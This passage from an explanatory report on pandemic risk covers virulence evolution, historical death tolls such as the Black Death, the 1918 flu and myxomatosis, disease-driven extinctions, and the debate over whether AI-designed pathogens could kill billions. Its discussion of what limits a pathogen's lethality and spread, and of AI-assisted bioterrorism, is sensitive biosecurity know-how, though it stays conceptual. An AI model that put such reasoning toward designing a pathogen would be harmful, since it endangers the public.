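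Despite its withdrawals elsewhere, the United States helped pay for CEPI's Bundibugyo vaccine programme through its State Department. The programme includes an mRNA vaccine from Moderna. In September 2026 Norway and Britain pledged most of a $240 million contribution to CEPI's work from 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026). The $240 million, spread over five years, is less than half the stated value of the cancelled American mRNA projects. IPPS will close at the end of February 2027, and another organisation is due to take over its tracking of emergency responses.

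International rules have advanced slowly. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, without the United States, which was leaving the organisation. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would set aside a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests for WHO to distribute, at least half of it as donations. That could shorten delays like those poor countries faced in getting COVID-19 vaccines. However, the details depend on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits, which countries were still negotiating in January 2026, with a deadline in May.

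### What AI could speed up

AI may help most by choosing better vaccine designs. VaxSeer, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicts which influenza strains a vaccine should target. In a test on ten past seasons, its developers calculated that its choices would have matched the circulating virus better than WHO's in nine seasons for one type of influenza, and at least as well in six for another. Because the test was retrospective, it does not show that anyone would have avoided illness.

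AI-designed drugs have reached patients too. AI helped find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost some. But the developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 30 months to get from choosing the target to the first human trial.

Faster design alone would save little time in a pandemic. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI, so even instant design would have saved less than two days of the eleven months it took to get authorised. AI could save more time by predicting which candidates will fail. It could also help researchers find immune measurements that reliably indicate protection, which would let regulators authorise a vaccine sooner. Manufacturers would still have to make the doses, and health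 officials would still have to persuade people to take them.

IPPS also mentions using AI to find new uses for existing drugs. This could be quicker than developing new ones because doctors already know a lot about the drugs' safety and factories already make them, as was the case with dexamethasone.

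## Do deadlier pathogens spread less?

Evolution might limit a pandemic's death toll even without vaccines, closed borders or air filters, if pathogens that kill quickly lose the chance to spread. Biologists agree that this happens in some diseases but disagree about how widely it applies. It's even less clear that it would happen with an engineered pathogen.

### The old belief that diseases become mild

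Biologists once widely believed that every disease becomes mild if it circulates for long enough. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* traces the history of this "avirulence hypothesis" (virulence is the harm a pathogen does to its host). Supporters of the hypothesis reasoned that a pathogen that destroys its hosts destroys its only resource. They took severe disease as a sign that the pathogen had only recently moved into a new species.

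The argument overlooks competition between strains. If a harsh strain infects more people before its hosts die than a mild strain does before its hosts recover, the harsh strain will become more common, even if that eventually leaves fewer hosts for both. Critics objected from the 1940s onwards, and experiments never confirmed a universal trend towards mildness. Ebert and Bull (2008) wrote that the field no longer entertained the idea. It stayed popular outside the field, and during the COVID-19 pandemic Zimmer (2022), a science journalist at *The New York Times*, was still explaining that no such law of nature exists.

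### The trade-off hypothesis

In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May proposed the theory that largely replaced it. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, explain it with a fuller formula for the basic reproduction number. In a population where everyone is susceptible,

R0 = β / (μ + ν + γ)

As before, β is the infection rate and γ is the recovery rate. The new terms are ν, the rate at which the infection kills hosts, and μ, the rate at which hosts die of other causes. The denominator is the total rate at which infections end, so a pathogen spreads further if it infects hosts faster or if each infection lasts longer.

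If β stayed the same, killing hosts would only reduce the pathogen's spread. Suppose β is 0.3 a day, γ is 0.1 a day, and deaths from other causes are rare enough to ignore. A harmless strain then has an R0 of 3. If ν rises from zero to 0.1 a day, half the hosts die, the average infection lasts half as long, and R0 falls to 1.5.

Anderson and May assumed that β and ν tend to rise together. A pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host is more likely to pass to someone else on any given day, but also more likely to kill the host. Very mild strains hardly spread, and very deadly ones kill their hosts too soon to spread much, so selection tends to favour intermediate virulence. Another version of the hypothesis links virulence to slower recovery, because the immune system takes longer to clear a more abundant pathogen.

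Under the trade-off hypothesis, strains somewhat more virulent than a mild one spread more, so deadlier pathogens don't always spread less.

"Intermediate" can also mislead, because ν is a death rate per day, not the share of infected hosts who die. That share depends on how ν compares with the recovery rate, so a pathogen with an intermediate ν can still kill most of the hosts it infects. Cressler and colleagues warn that common measures of virulence, such as the case fatality rate, can change in the opposite direction to ν as a pathogen evolves.

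Direct evidence for the trade-off is scarce. Cressler and colleagues found that few experiments had measured the rates of death, transmission and recovery used in the theory. Some biologists doubt the theory because of this, while others think the evidence is scarce because the experiments are difficult.

Experiments have supported some of the theory's predictions. A parasite that passes from parent to offspring needs its host to survive and breed, so it should evolve to do less harm. In several experiments, parasites became milder when researchers increased this kind of transmission, and more harmful when they increased spread between unrelated hosts. The biologist Paul Ewald also predicted that insect-borne diseases would be more harmful than diseases that spread directly, but later mathematical models showed that this doesn't follow in general, and the evidence is mixed.

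### Myxomatosis in Australian rabbits

Anderson and May developed their idea partly to explain what had happened to Australia's rabbits. European settlers had introduced rabbits in the nineteenth century, and the rabbits ruined crops and stripped the land of vegetation. In 1950 the authorities released the myxoma virus to control them. The virus causes only a harmless lump on the skin of its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, and the first strain killed an estimated 99.8% of those it infected.

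Mosquitoes spread myxoma virus throughout the rabbits' range in Australia within five years. Rabbit numbers fell by more than 90%, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023).

The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected virus from the field over the following decades and tested it on laboratory rabbits. Those rabbits had no inherited resistance, so any change in their death rate reflected a change in the virus. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly milder strains became dominant within two years, even though the authorities kept releasing the original type. These strains still killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* puts the death rate at 70% to 95% for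 most of the strains that replaced the original.

The milder strains probably spread more because they gave mosquitoes more time to bite infected rabbits. Rabbits with the original strain usually died within two weeks, while those with the strains that became most common lived for about 17 to 28 days. Strains that killed fewer than half of the laboratory rabbits never became common, which is consistent with selection favouring intermediate virulence.

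The rabbits also evolved resistance. Cooke and colleagues gathered results from 37 trials between 1950 and 1995 in which researchers infected wild rabbits with strains of known virulence. Average resistance, which here mostly means the ability to survive infection, rose by about 2.4 standard deviations in the first ten years. On their scale, a virus that killed 88% of the original rabbits would kill about 12% of rabbits with the new average resistance.

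Resistance then barely changed for 10 to 15 years before rising sharply again. The second rise followed the spread of European rabbit fleas, which scientists had introduced as additional carriers of the virus. Cooke and colleagues argue that outside conditions such as the fleas and the food supply shaped the rabbits' evolution, so it was not simply a steady arms race with the virus.

The virus did not keep getting milder either. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports tests of viruses from the 1990s on laboratory rabbits without resistance. Most caused a highly lethal immune collapse similar to septic shock, which viruses from the 1950s had not caused. One plausible explanation is that resistant rabbits recover from mild strains too quickly to spread them far, which gives harsher strains an advantage. Zimmer describes a later study by Andrew Read of Pennsylvania State University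 and his colleagues in which the virus seemed to be evolving to spread faster.

As resistance grew, Australia's rabbit population partly recovered. It fell again after the fleas arrived, recovered once more, and then dropped in the 1990s when a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, began to spread. In Britain, where fleas were already common when myxomatosis arrived in 1953, rabbit numbers did not rise sharply until about 1990.

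The second virus has followed a different course from the first. At a conference covered in *Tenth Scientific Biennial Meeting of the Australasian Virology Society*, Tanja Strive explained that it appears to be evolving towards high virulence because insects can pick it up from dead rabbits. If so, the virus can still spread after a rabbit dies, so killing the rabbit reduces transmission much less.

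### What the rabbits imply for people

Myxomatosis shows that an extremely lethal disease can still spread. The trade-off hypothesis describes where virulence tends to settle after a pathogen has evolved in a host for some time. It does not limit how virulent a pathogen can be when it first enters a new host species, and the myxoma virus had evolved in a different one.

Evolution towards mildness also did little to help the first rabbits that caught the virus. After two years of selection, the dominant strains still killed at least nine in ten of the rabbits they infected. If a disease reduced the human population by the same proportion as myxomatosis reduced Australia's rabbits, fewer than 830 million people would be left.

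People could not evolve resistance nearly as fast. The average breeding rabbit is about a year old, so the large gain in resistance during the first decade took about ten generations, which for people would be 250 to 300 years. Surviving rabbits also bred quickly and had plenty of food once most of their competitors were dead. Human survivors would rebuild much more slowly and would have to keep farms and hospitals running in the meantime.

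In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. Rabbits cannot isolate the sick, develop vaccines or decide to stay away from one another. Mosquitoes carried myxoma between rabbits that never met, and the government deliberately released the virus many times. Yet even with a fatality rate of 99.8%, rabbits never came close to disappearing from Australia. Myxomatosis is evidence that a disease can cause an enormous population crash without causing extinction.

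### Smallpox, HIV and SARS-CoV-2

Human diseases show no general trend towards mildness. Smallpox had infected people for well over a thousand years by the twentieth century, yet its main form still killed about 30% of patients. A much milder form, which killed about 1%, spread in parts of Africa and the Americas from the late nineteenth century, but the severe form persisted in Asia until vaccination eliminated it in 1975. Any general selection for milder smallpox was far too slow to help most of the people who caught it.

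HIV may be one of the better human examples of the trade-off, although without treatment it kills nearly everyone it infects, usually after about ten years. Fraser, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2007) estimated that people with an intermediate amount of HIV in their blood infect the most others over the course of the infection. People with more virus are more infectious but die sooner, and those with less live longer but rarely pass it on. The typical amounts in two groups of patients, in Zambia and the Netherlands, were close to this level. So selection may well have favoured intermediate virulence in HIV, but that level is still fatal without treatment.

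SARS-CoV-2 became more severe before it became milder. Read, quoted by Penn State, points out that the Delta variant was more contagious than the original virus and more likely to cause severe illness. Omicron, which replaced Delta, spread even faster and was less severe, although growing immunity makes the difference in severity hard to measure. Omicron came from a separate branch of the virus's family tree, so it was not a weakened form of Delta.

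The course was probably uneven because the deaths had little effect on transmission. Most people who died of COVID-19 did so weeks after infection, when they had already done most of their spreading, so a variant that killed fewer of them would have gained almost no advantage. Selection strongly favoured variants that spread faster or partly escaped immunity, and severity rose or fell as a side effect.

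### Claus Wilke's case that COVID-19 was near the worst

In 2026 the biologist Claus Wilke, who develops and tests AI systems for designing proteins, published an essay against fears of AI-designed "superviruses", in reply to a warning by the economist Noah Smith. Belshaw quotes the essay at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepts that somebody may one day cause harm with an AI-designed agent, perhaps killing up to a couple of thousand people. But he is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is nothing to worry about for at least a few decades.

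Wilke thinks there is generally a trade-off between how lethal a virus is and how easily it spreads. He contrasts seasonal flu, which passes easily between people and is usually survivable, with H5N1 bird flu, which causes much more severe disease but has never caused a human pandemic. He sees no good reason to think AI could get around such trade-offs. The basic science doesn't exist, he says, and an AI could not supply it without long and expensive experiments.

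The rest of his argument concerns behaviour. COVID-19 was severe enough to kill millions, but so many infections were mild that people could dismiss the danger and keep spreading the virus. He thinks a much more lethal disease would kill fewer people overall. He therefore considers COVID-19 already "close to ideal" for causing worldwide illness and death, and doubts that a designed virus could do more damage.

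Americans avoided shops when local deaths rose, even without an order to stay at home, which supports the argument from behaviour. But the influenza pandemic of 1918 is evidence against the claim that COVID-19 was close to the worst case. By most estimates, the 1918 flu killed at least 1% of humanity, about three times the share in the highest estimate for COVID-19. Medicine was far worse in 1918, which explains some of the difference, but the pandemic still shows that a respiratory disease can be considerably deadlier than COVID-19 and spread around the world.

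In Wilke's biological trade-off, the features that make a virus severe also make it harder to pass on. This differs from Anderson and May's theory, in which more virulent pathogens transmit faster but kill their hosts sooner. Wilke's version may be true of influenza, but a comparison of two viruses is weak evidence for a general rule, and smallpox was both severe and contagious. He also acknowledges that epidemiologists have reasonable concerns about an H5N1 pandemic. The absence of one so far doesn't show that biology rules it out.

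His point about missing experiments is stronger. A computer model can't reliably predict how an unfamiliar virus would spread and behave in a population if nobody has collected the data it needs. But this is true of research today and doesn't set a permanent limit. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) and *Large genome models used to design new viruses* both report that the viruses AI systems designed in work published in 2025 and 2026 infect only bacteria.

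Other virologists who reject the most extreme predictions still take the threat seriously. In the interview *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber and Wiley (2026) discuss why the danger might be real without threatening civilization. Jason Kaelber, a structural virologist at Rutgers University, thinks much of the safety debate focuses on the wrong targets, and he looks for a practical approach between alarm and dismissal.

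### Does nature's record set a ceiling?

The main reply to arguments like Wilke's is that natural selection favours strains that spread, and deaths are a by-product. The worst diseases in history therefore arose without selection for a high death toll. Somebody who wanted to cause deaths would have a different aim, so the natural record need not be the upper limit. Similarly, wild grasses produced nothing like modern maize until farmers began selecting for large cobs.

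But maize can barely reproduce without farmers, and an engineered pathogen would have to spread without its designer's help. The designer could choose its initial traits but couldn't control how it evolved once it spread. It would mutate as it passed from person to person, and mutants that spread better would replace those that spread worse. If high lethality reduced transmission, selection would tend to make the pathogen less lethal.

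That process might take too long to save many people. A biosecurity researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* says it is debatable how quickly selection would favour a less lethal virus, but that it would not be fast enough "for humanity's liking". The evidence from rabbits supports this, as does COVID-19, which had spread around the world before the first variants that noticeably changed its severity became common.

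Selection might not even make a pathogen less deadly. It removes traits that slow transmission, and COVID-19 showed that deaths do not always slow it much. Experiments that Cressler and colleagues review also suggest that early in an outbreak, when susceptible hosts are plentiful, selection can favour parasites that spread quickly and do more harm. The counter-reply is therefore a better argument against a very lethal disease persisting for centuries than against a terrible first wave.

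Much of the disagreement is about why diseases that are extremely lethal and also spread very widely among people are rare in nature. The biology of infection may make such pathogens impossible, in which case no designer could create one. Or they may be possible but seldom arise, or soon lose out to strains that spread better, in which case a designer might produce something that evolution had not. The historical record would look much the same either way, so it cannot settle the question. It does suggest that such pathogens are hard to produce, since an enormous number of microbes have infected people over thousands of generations without wiping out the species.

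## What are the worst losses disease has caused?

Some natural diseases have killed a large part of a continent's population, and a few have killed most of the people in a village. Disease has also helped wipe out a small number of animal species.

### The Black Death

The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, reached Mediterranean Europe in 1347 and spread through most of the continent within five years. Nineteenth-century historians estimated that it killed at least a quarter of Europeans. Later historians studied administrative records from parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and many now put the toll at about half the population, or 50 million people.

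The higher figure assumes that places without good records suffered as badly as places with them. Many of the records also come from towns, although at least three quarters of the people in every region of Europe lived in the countryside. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues tested the assumption with pollen in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* (2022). Pollen settles in layers in lakes and wetlands, so a sediment core shows which plants grew nearby at different times. If half the farmers in a region died, the survivors would abandon fields, cereal pollen would decline and trees would spread. The researchers compared 1,634 samples from 261 sites, from the century before the Black Death and the century after.

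Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In central Italy, woodland also grew over former fields. But farming continued or expanded in much of central and eastern Europe, and in parts of Ireland and Iberia. The pollen trends in Sweden and Poland agreed with the trends in records of a tax that both countries paid to the pope.

The pollen study is good evidence that the Black Death did not kill half the population everywhere, but it doesn't establish a new death toll for Europe. A region where farming held steady probably did not lose half its people, but it could have lost a tenth. In Poland, settlers were clearing new land during the fourteenth century, which might have hidden moderate losses. The samples from each site were 58 years apart on average, so they also reflect later outbreaks of plague. There were also too few sites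 to analyse central and northern England or the Low Countries, where historians have studied the Black Death closely.

The world had roughly 400 million people at the time of the Black Death. Between 25 and 50 million deaths in Europe would have been 6% to 13% of humanity, and plague also killed many people in western Asia and North Africa. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of humanity, a far larger share than COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a similar share for a plague pandemic in the sixth century, though some historians think it killed far fewer people. Medieval doctors did not know what caused plague and had no antibiotics, which now cure most patients who receive them early.

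### The influenza pandemic of 1918

Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from 17.4 million to 100 million, or about 1% to 5% of the world's population (ÓhÉigeartaigh 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). *The influenza of 1918* (Humphreys 2018) gives a toll of 50 million or more and says the virus infected almost everyone and made a third of humanity ill.

About 1.8 billion people were alive in 1918, so 50 million deaths would be 2.8% of them. The virus's IFR was about 2.8% if nearly everyone caught it, or about 8% if it infected only the third of humanity who became ill. Both figures are several times the IFR of COVID-19 before vaccines.

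The range is wide because many countries recorded deaths poorly. Estimates for Japan based on death registration put the toll at 257,000 to 481,000, less than 0.9% of the population. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) instead used population counts from each prefecture and estimated a loss of about 2 million people, or 3.6% to 3.7% of the population. Population counts can also reflect migration and fewer births, so some of that loss may not have been deaths. Still, if registration missed so many deaths in Japan, the lowest worldwide estimates are probably too low.

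Death rates also differed between countries, by a factor of about 40 in one comparison that *The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* cites. The pandemic killed about 0.2% of people in Denmark, 4% to 5.8% in Kenya and up to 8% in one Indian province. Different methods account for some of the gap, but poverty, hunger and poor medical care probably account for much of it. Many victims died of bacterial pneumonia that followed the influenza, and doctors had no antibiotics to treat it.

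### Two Samoas and a village in Labrador

In November 1918 the steamship *Talune* brought influenza from Auckland to Western Samoa, which New Zealand then governed. Officials let sick passengers ashore. About 8,500 of the territory's 38,000 people (22%) died, most of them within two months.

American Samoa lies a little over 100 kilometres to the east. Its governor, John Poyer, learned of the danger and put arriving ships under strict quarantine, while local people patrolled the coast and turned boats away. American Samoa recorded no deaths from the pandemic.

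The two territories had similar climates and ways of life, and many families had relatives in both, so the quarantine is by far the most likely reason for the difference. It worked by keeping the virus out, as New Zealand's border closure did with COVID-19 a century later. American Samoans would presumably have been just as vulnerable if the *Talune* had landed there.

Even if everyone in Western Samoa caught the virus, at least 22% of infections must have been fatal, compared with perhaps 3% worldwide. One reason is that so many people fell ill at once that few could fetch water, cook or look after the sick.

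The same problem was much worse in Okak, an Inuit settlement on the coast of Labrador. A mission ship brought influenza there in early November 1918, and about 204 of the 263 residents had died by the end of the year. Sick families could not collect firewood or food as winter set in. Some people who might have survived the infection with basic nursing probably died of cold, thirst or hunger.

Nobody knows how many of the deaths in Okak were due to lack of care. The residents may also have had less immunity from earlier influenza epidemics than people in cities. But a 1968 measles epidemic among the Yanomami of the Amazon suggests that care matters a great deal. James Neel and colleagues, who studied the epidemic, thought that the collapse of village life caused many of the deaths, and found little sign that the Yanomami were biologically more vulnerable than other people.

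Okak is also an extreme example. Influenza reached a huge number of small communities in 1918, and historians tend to write about the ones it nearly destroyed. Okak's death rate of 78% shows what can happen when everyday care breaks down, but is a poor guide to what would happen across a whole country.

### The Americas after 1492

The collapse of the Indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived is the largest continent-wide loss of people that disease has helped cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Koch and colleagues (2019) that epidemics killed 90% of this population. In their reconstruction, the population fell from about 60 million in 1492 to about 6 million a century later.

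The starting figure is very uncertain because nobody counted the population before Europeans arrived. Scholars' estimates range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. The share who died is somewhat less uncertain, since many local records also show declines of 80% or more, but those records usually begin after the first epidemics.

The 90% was not the result of a single epidemic. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases arrived one after another, in populations that had no immunity to them. If six epidemics each killed a third of the people alive at the time, and the population did not recover between them, the share left would be

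(2/3)^6 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. Each epidemic could therefore have been less deadly than the highest estimates for the Black Death, and together they could still have killed nine people in ten.

Disease was also not the only cause. On Hispaniola, the first Caribbean island the Spanish colonised, a count in 1514 found about 26,000 Indigenous people, down from probably several hundred thousand in 1492. The island's first recorded smallpox epidemic began only in 1518. Earlier epidemics may have gone unrecorded, but forced labour, violence and hunger had clearly killed a great many people by then.

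These causes also made one another worse. Colonists took farmers from their fields, and hungry people were less likely to survive infection. Wars and slave raids drove refugees into crowded settlements where disease spread easily, and families living under forced labour had fewer children to replace the dead. The 90% figure therefore estimates the combined effect of disease and conquest, and is not a reliable guide to the death rate of a new disease in an otherwise secure population.

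Some peoples lost even more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite losses of 86% among the Massachusett, 95% among the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% among the Western Abenaki, all in what is now the north-eastern United States. Several diseases struck these peoples at about the same time. The figures come from comparing rough population estimates, so they may also include people who fled or joined their neighbours. Western Abenaki people survived and still live in the region.

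| Population | Approximate size beforehand | Share lost | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okak, 1918 influenza | 263 | 78% | Two months |
| Western Samoa, 1918 influenza | 38,000 | 22% | Mostly within two months |
| Indigenous peoples of the Americas, disease and conquest | 60 million, very uncertain | 90% | A century |
| Europe, Black Death | 80 to 100 million | 25% to 50% | Five years |
| World, 1918 influenza | 1.8 billion | 1% to 5% | About two years |

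The 1918 influenza killed a far smaller share of people worldwide than it did in Okak and Western Samoa, because nearly everyone survived in places like Denmark. A pandemic could kill a fifth of humanity only if conditions as bad as those in Western Samoa occurred almost everywhere.

### Why disease rarely causes extinction

*Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (De Castro and Bolker, 2005) explains that in the simplest models, a disease cannot kill every member of its host species, because the parasite always dies out first.

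The reason is that sick animals infect fewer others as the population shrinks. Suppose a disease kills every animal it infects, and each animal's contacts are proportional to the number of animals in the area. If each case infects three others in a population of 30,000, it will infect only one other when 10,000 are left, and fewer after that. The epidemic then declines, but the animals already infected still spread the disease, so the population keeps falling. By the final size equation, about 94% of the animals die and 1,800 survive.

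The same process can leave a small population with too few survivors to recover. If each case at first infects five others, only 0.7% of the animals escape infection. That is 210 out of 30,000, but only three or four out of 500. The survivors might not find mates, and a storm or a bad winter could kill them all.

Differences between individuals also protect a species. Some animals survive infection and become immune, and some inherit resistance and pass it on. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* reports that in simulated wildlife epidemics, extinction was least likely when animals could recover with immunity, and generally less likely when the population could adapt.

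De Castro and Bolker found that the causes of disease-induced extinction cited most often in field studies were a small population before the epidemic and the presence of a reservoir, meaning another species or a part of the environment in which the pathogen persists. The simplest models leave out both. A reservoir can keep infecting a rare species long after it has become too scarce to sustain the disease by itself.

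Contacts may also stay frequent as a population shrinks, for example because animals still seek out mates. Tasmanian devils suffer from a contagious cancer that they spread by biting one another, often during mating. Biologists feared that it would wipe them out. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006) reported that no pathogen with a single host species was known to have driven that host extinct. The devils have survived so far, and *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (2024) reports rapid evolution in genes linked to resistance.

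Recorded extinctions fit the theory fairly well. McCallum and colleagues cite a review that attributed only 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions (3.7%) to infectious disease. The true share is probably higher, because biologists rarely examined the last members of a species for infections, and several causes often acted together. Hawaii lost at least 12 species of land birds around 1900, about when avian malaria first appeared there. Nobody can now test whether those birds were vulnerable to malaria, but several surviving species live only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for the disease to spread.

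### The rats of Christmas Island

The best evidence that disease wiped out a mammal species comes from Christmas Island, a 135-square-kilometre territory in the Indian Ocean. Maclear's rat and the bulldog rat lived only there. Black rats came ashore from a ship in 1899. Within a few years people saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths in daylight, and by 1908 both native species were apparently extinct.

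A parasitologist who visited at the time suspected a blood parasite carried by the black rats' fleas. A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested 21 museum specimens for the parasite's DNA. They found it in six specimens collected after the black rats arrived and in none of the three collected before.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The three early specimens were all bulldog rats, and the later native specimens were all Maclear's rats, so the researchers could not compare specimens of either species from before and after 1899. Only two of the six infected specimens were native rats, and a second laboratory confirmed the result for just one of them. The other four were black rats, including some that earlier scientists had mistaken for hybrids.

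Black rats might instead have eaten Christmas Island's native rats or taken their food. Wyatt and colleagues think this is less likely than disease, because black rats live alongside another rat species on eight of the Marshall Islands, and because Christmas Island's native shrew survived until at least 1985. The reports of widespread sickness also point to disease. Disease is the most plausible main cause, but the DNA shows only that the parasite was present while the native rats were disappearing.

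The case matches both conditions de Castro and Bolker describe. The native rats lived on one small island, and most black rats survive the infection, so they could keep spreading it.

### Frogs and the chytrid fungus

Chytridiomycosis, a skin disease of amphibians, is linked to more extinctions than any other disease. One fungus causes it in frogs and a related fungus causes it in salamanders. The frog fungus came from the Korean peninsula, and the trade in live amphibians spread it around the world over the past century. Tadpoles and more tolerant frog species can carry it, so it persists in streams and ponds while vulnerable species disappear.

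In a 2019 study, Ben Scheele and colleagues linked the fungal disease chytridiomycosis to declines in 501 amphibian species, about 6% of the roughly 8,400 described. Those declines include 90 presumed extinctions, about 1% of described species.

Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce the study's ratings of the evidence for each species. When they used the published data table, more than half the ratings changed, many to the lowest level, which meant expert opinion alone. The study had rated 23 species as having robust data from before and after the decline, but for more than three quarters of those, Lambert and colleagues could not clearly confirm the rating from the references given.

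In *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied that the table held only part of their evidence. They had also drawn on 454 publications and the knowledge of specialists who had worked with the species. Many of the declines happened before scientists described the fungus in 1998, so reports from the time could not have mentioned it. They added that their critics' method cast doubt even on some of the best-documented collapses.

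The reply explains why the ratings were hard to reproduce, but outsiders still cannot check many of them. Both sides agree that the fungus has devastated amphibians, but they dispute which species it affected and how many.

An older study, Heard, Smith and Ripp's *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (2011), also found little direct evidence. Among threatened and extinct amphibian species thought to be at risk from the disease, it found confirmed cases of illness in only 14%. The fungus may still have harmed some of the other 86%, because researchers have never tested most amphibian species for it.

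It is also hard to be sure that a rare frog is extinct. Re:wild's *conservationists call for global investment in safeguarding harlequin toads* reports that thirty species of harlequin toad once feared extinct are returning in small numbers, but some other species probably died out before scientists had described them. McCallum and colleagues estimate that the fungus caused more than 70 extinctions. The exact total is uncertain, but this one disease has probably caused dozens of extinctions across several continents.

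### Large and widespread mammals

There is no comparable list for mammals. In *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, MacPhee and Greenwood (2013) found that only the Christmas Island study met reasonable standards for showing that disease was the main cause of a mammal's extinction. More than 80% of the 80 to 90 mammal species that died out in the past 500 years lived on islands, where populations are small and have often never been exposed to diseases that are common elsewhere.

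Widespread mammal species have survived enormous losses from disease. Bacterial infections have killed up to 60% of all saiga, a central Asian antelope, in a single outbreak. Since 2006 a fungus has killed millions of hibernating bats in North America and wiped out some species locally, although European bats live with the same fungus and seem unharmed. Australia's rabbits survived myxomatosis.

MacPhee and the virologist Preston Marx had earlier suggested that diseases spread by people or their animals killed off many large mammals in prehistoric times. If true, this would be an important exception, but MacPhee and Greenwood acknowledge that the fossil evidence is inadequate. So no large, widely dispersed mammal species is known to have died out from disease alone. But the evidence covers only a few centuries in detail, and biologists could easily have missed the role of disease in older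 extinctions.

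## Could a pandemic kill billions, or everyone?

People who warn of an extinction-level pandemic, one that kills everyone or leaves too few survivors for the species to recover, mostly accept this historical record and agree that natural disease is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. They worry about engineered pathogens, for which they think history is a poor guide.

### The strongest claims

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case that an engineered pandemic could cause an existential catastrophe, by which he means extinction or a collapse with no recovery. He thinks civilisation would probably survive a worldwide pandemic with a death rate similar to the Black Death's, because the Black Death did not bring down civilisation across Europe. But he considers engineered pandemics over 300 times as likely as natural ones to cause an existential catastrophe.

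Ord gives several reasons. Biotechnology is improving quickly, and he sees no fundamental barrier to further progress. Dangerous microbes have repeatedly escaped from laboratories. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and Ord thinks a state might one day want a pathogen that threatens everyone, as the ultimate deterrent. As techniques become cheaper, more people can use them, and a few of them may want to cause mass death.

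80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, argues in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* that biotechnology may be approaching the point where somebody could cause a pandemic that kills more than half of all people. It says such a pandemic might even cause human extinction, though it accepts that there is "reasonable debate" about this. Its main reason is that someone designing a pathogen, unlike natural selection, could aim to make it deadly. 80,000 Hours finds it hard to place any upper limit on the number of people that a group with enough skill, money and determination could kill.

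Noah Smith, the economist whom Wilke was answering, later came to a similar view. In 2023 he argued that language models could not destroy humanity. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he says he fears AI-assisted bioterrorism most, and thinks a successful attack could end civilisation and quite possibly the species. He changed his mind mainly because AI systems had learned to write and run software by themselves. He expects laboratories to become automated too, and competition to push people out of the process. But he writes "I don't know" about whether such an attack is possible, and adds that he is not an expert in biology.

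Smith also cites a test of practical laboratory knowledge in which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and virologists with PhDs scored 22.1% in their own specialities. Newer models are much more capable. The result is a good reason to think AI could help more people do difficult laboratory work, but it isn't evidence of how many people a disease could kill.

All three arguments give fairly good reasons to expect that more people will be able to attempt an attack. But their claim that an attack could kill billions rests mostly on the lack of a known limit on the death toll, and biology may well set a limit that nobody has identified.

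### Thorstad's objection

In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) examined each argument in Ord's chapter. He found familiar facts that sceptics also accept, but very little to connect them to human extinction.

Ord concludes from past laboratory escapes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for work on a pathogen that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu or worse. Thorstad replies that a pandemic like the 1918 flu would not threaten the human species. He notes that a thousand-page report for the US government on risky pathogen research never mentioned existential risk, and that its largest modelled death toll was 80 million, about 1% of humanity.

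Thorstad also thinks Ord reports only the frightening parts of the Soviet program's history. He quotes a weapons expert who judged that, as far as anyone can tell, the Soviet Union worked for 20 years without producing a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. For deterrence, states already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim. Ord names the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as a group that wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad disputes this and adds that a motive would not show that anyone had the means.

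Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections to the essay. Thorstad had written that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include one existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes answered that the useful question is how many of 10,000 *different* pandemics would kill more than 50% or 90% of the people they infected. He also said that amateur biology in 2023 is weak evidence about amateur biology in 2085. Another reader suspected that the Soviet Union had kept the most dangerous parts of its programme the most secret.

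These points are fair and weaken the evidence against a high risk, but the argument for one is still missing. Thorstad's critics similarly complained that he called Ord's estimate far too high without offering his own.

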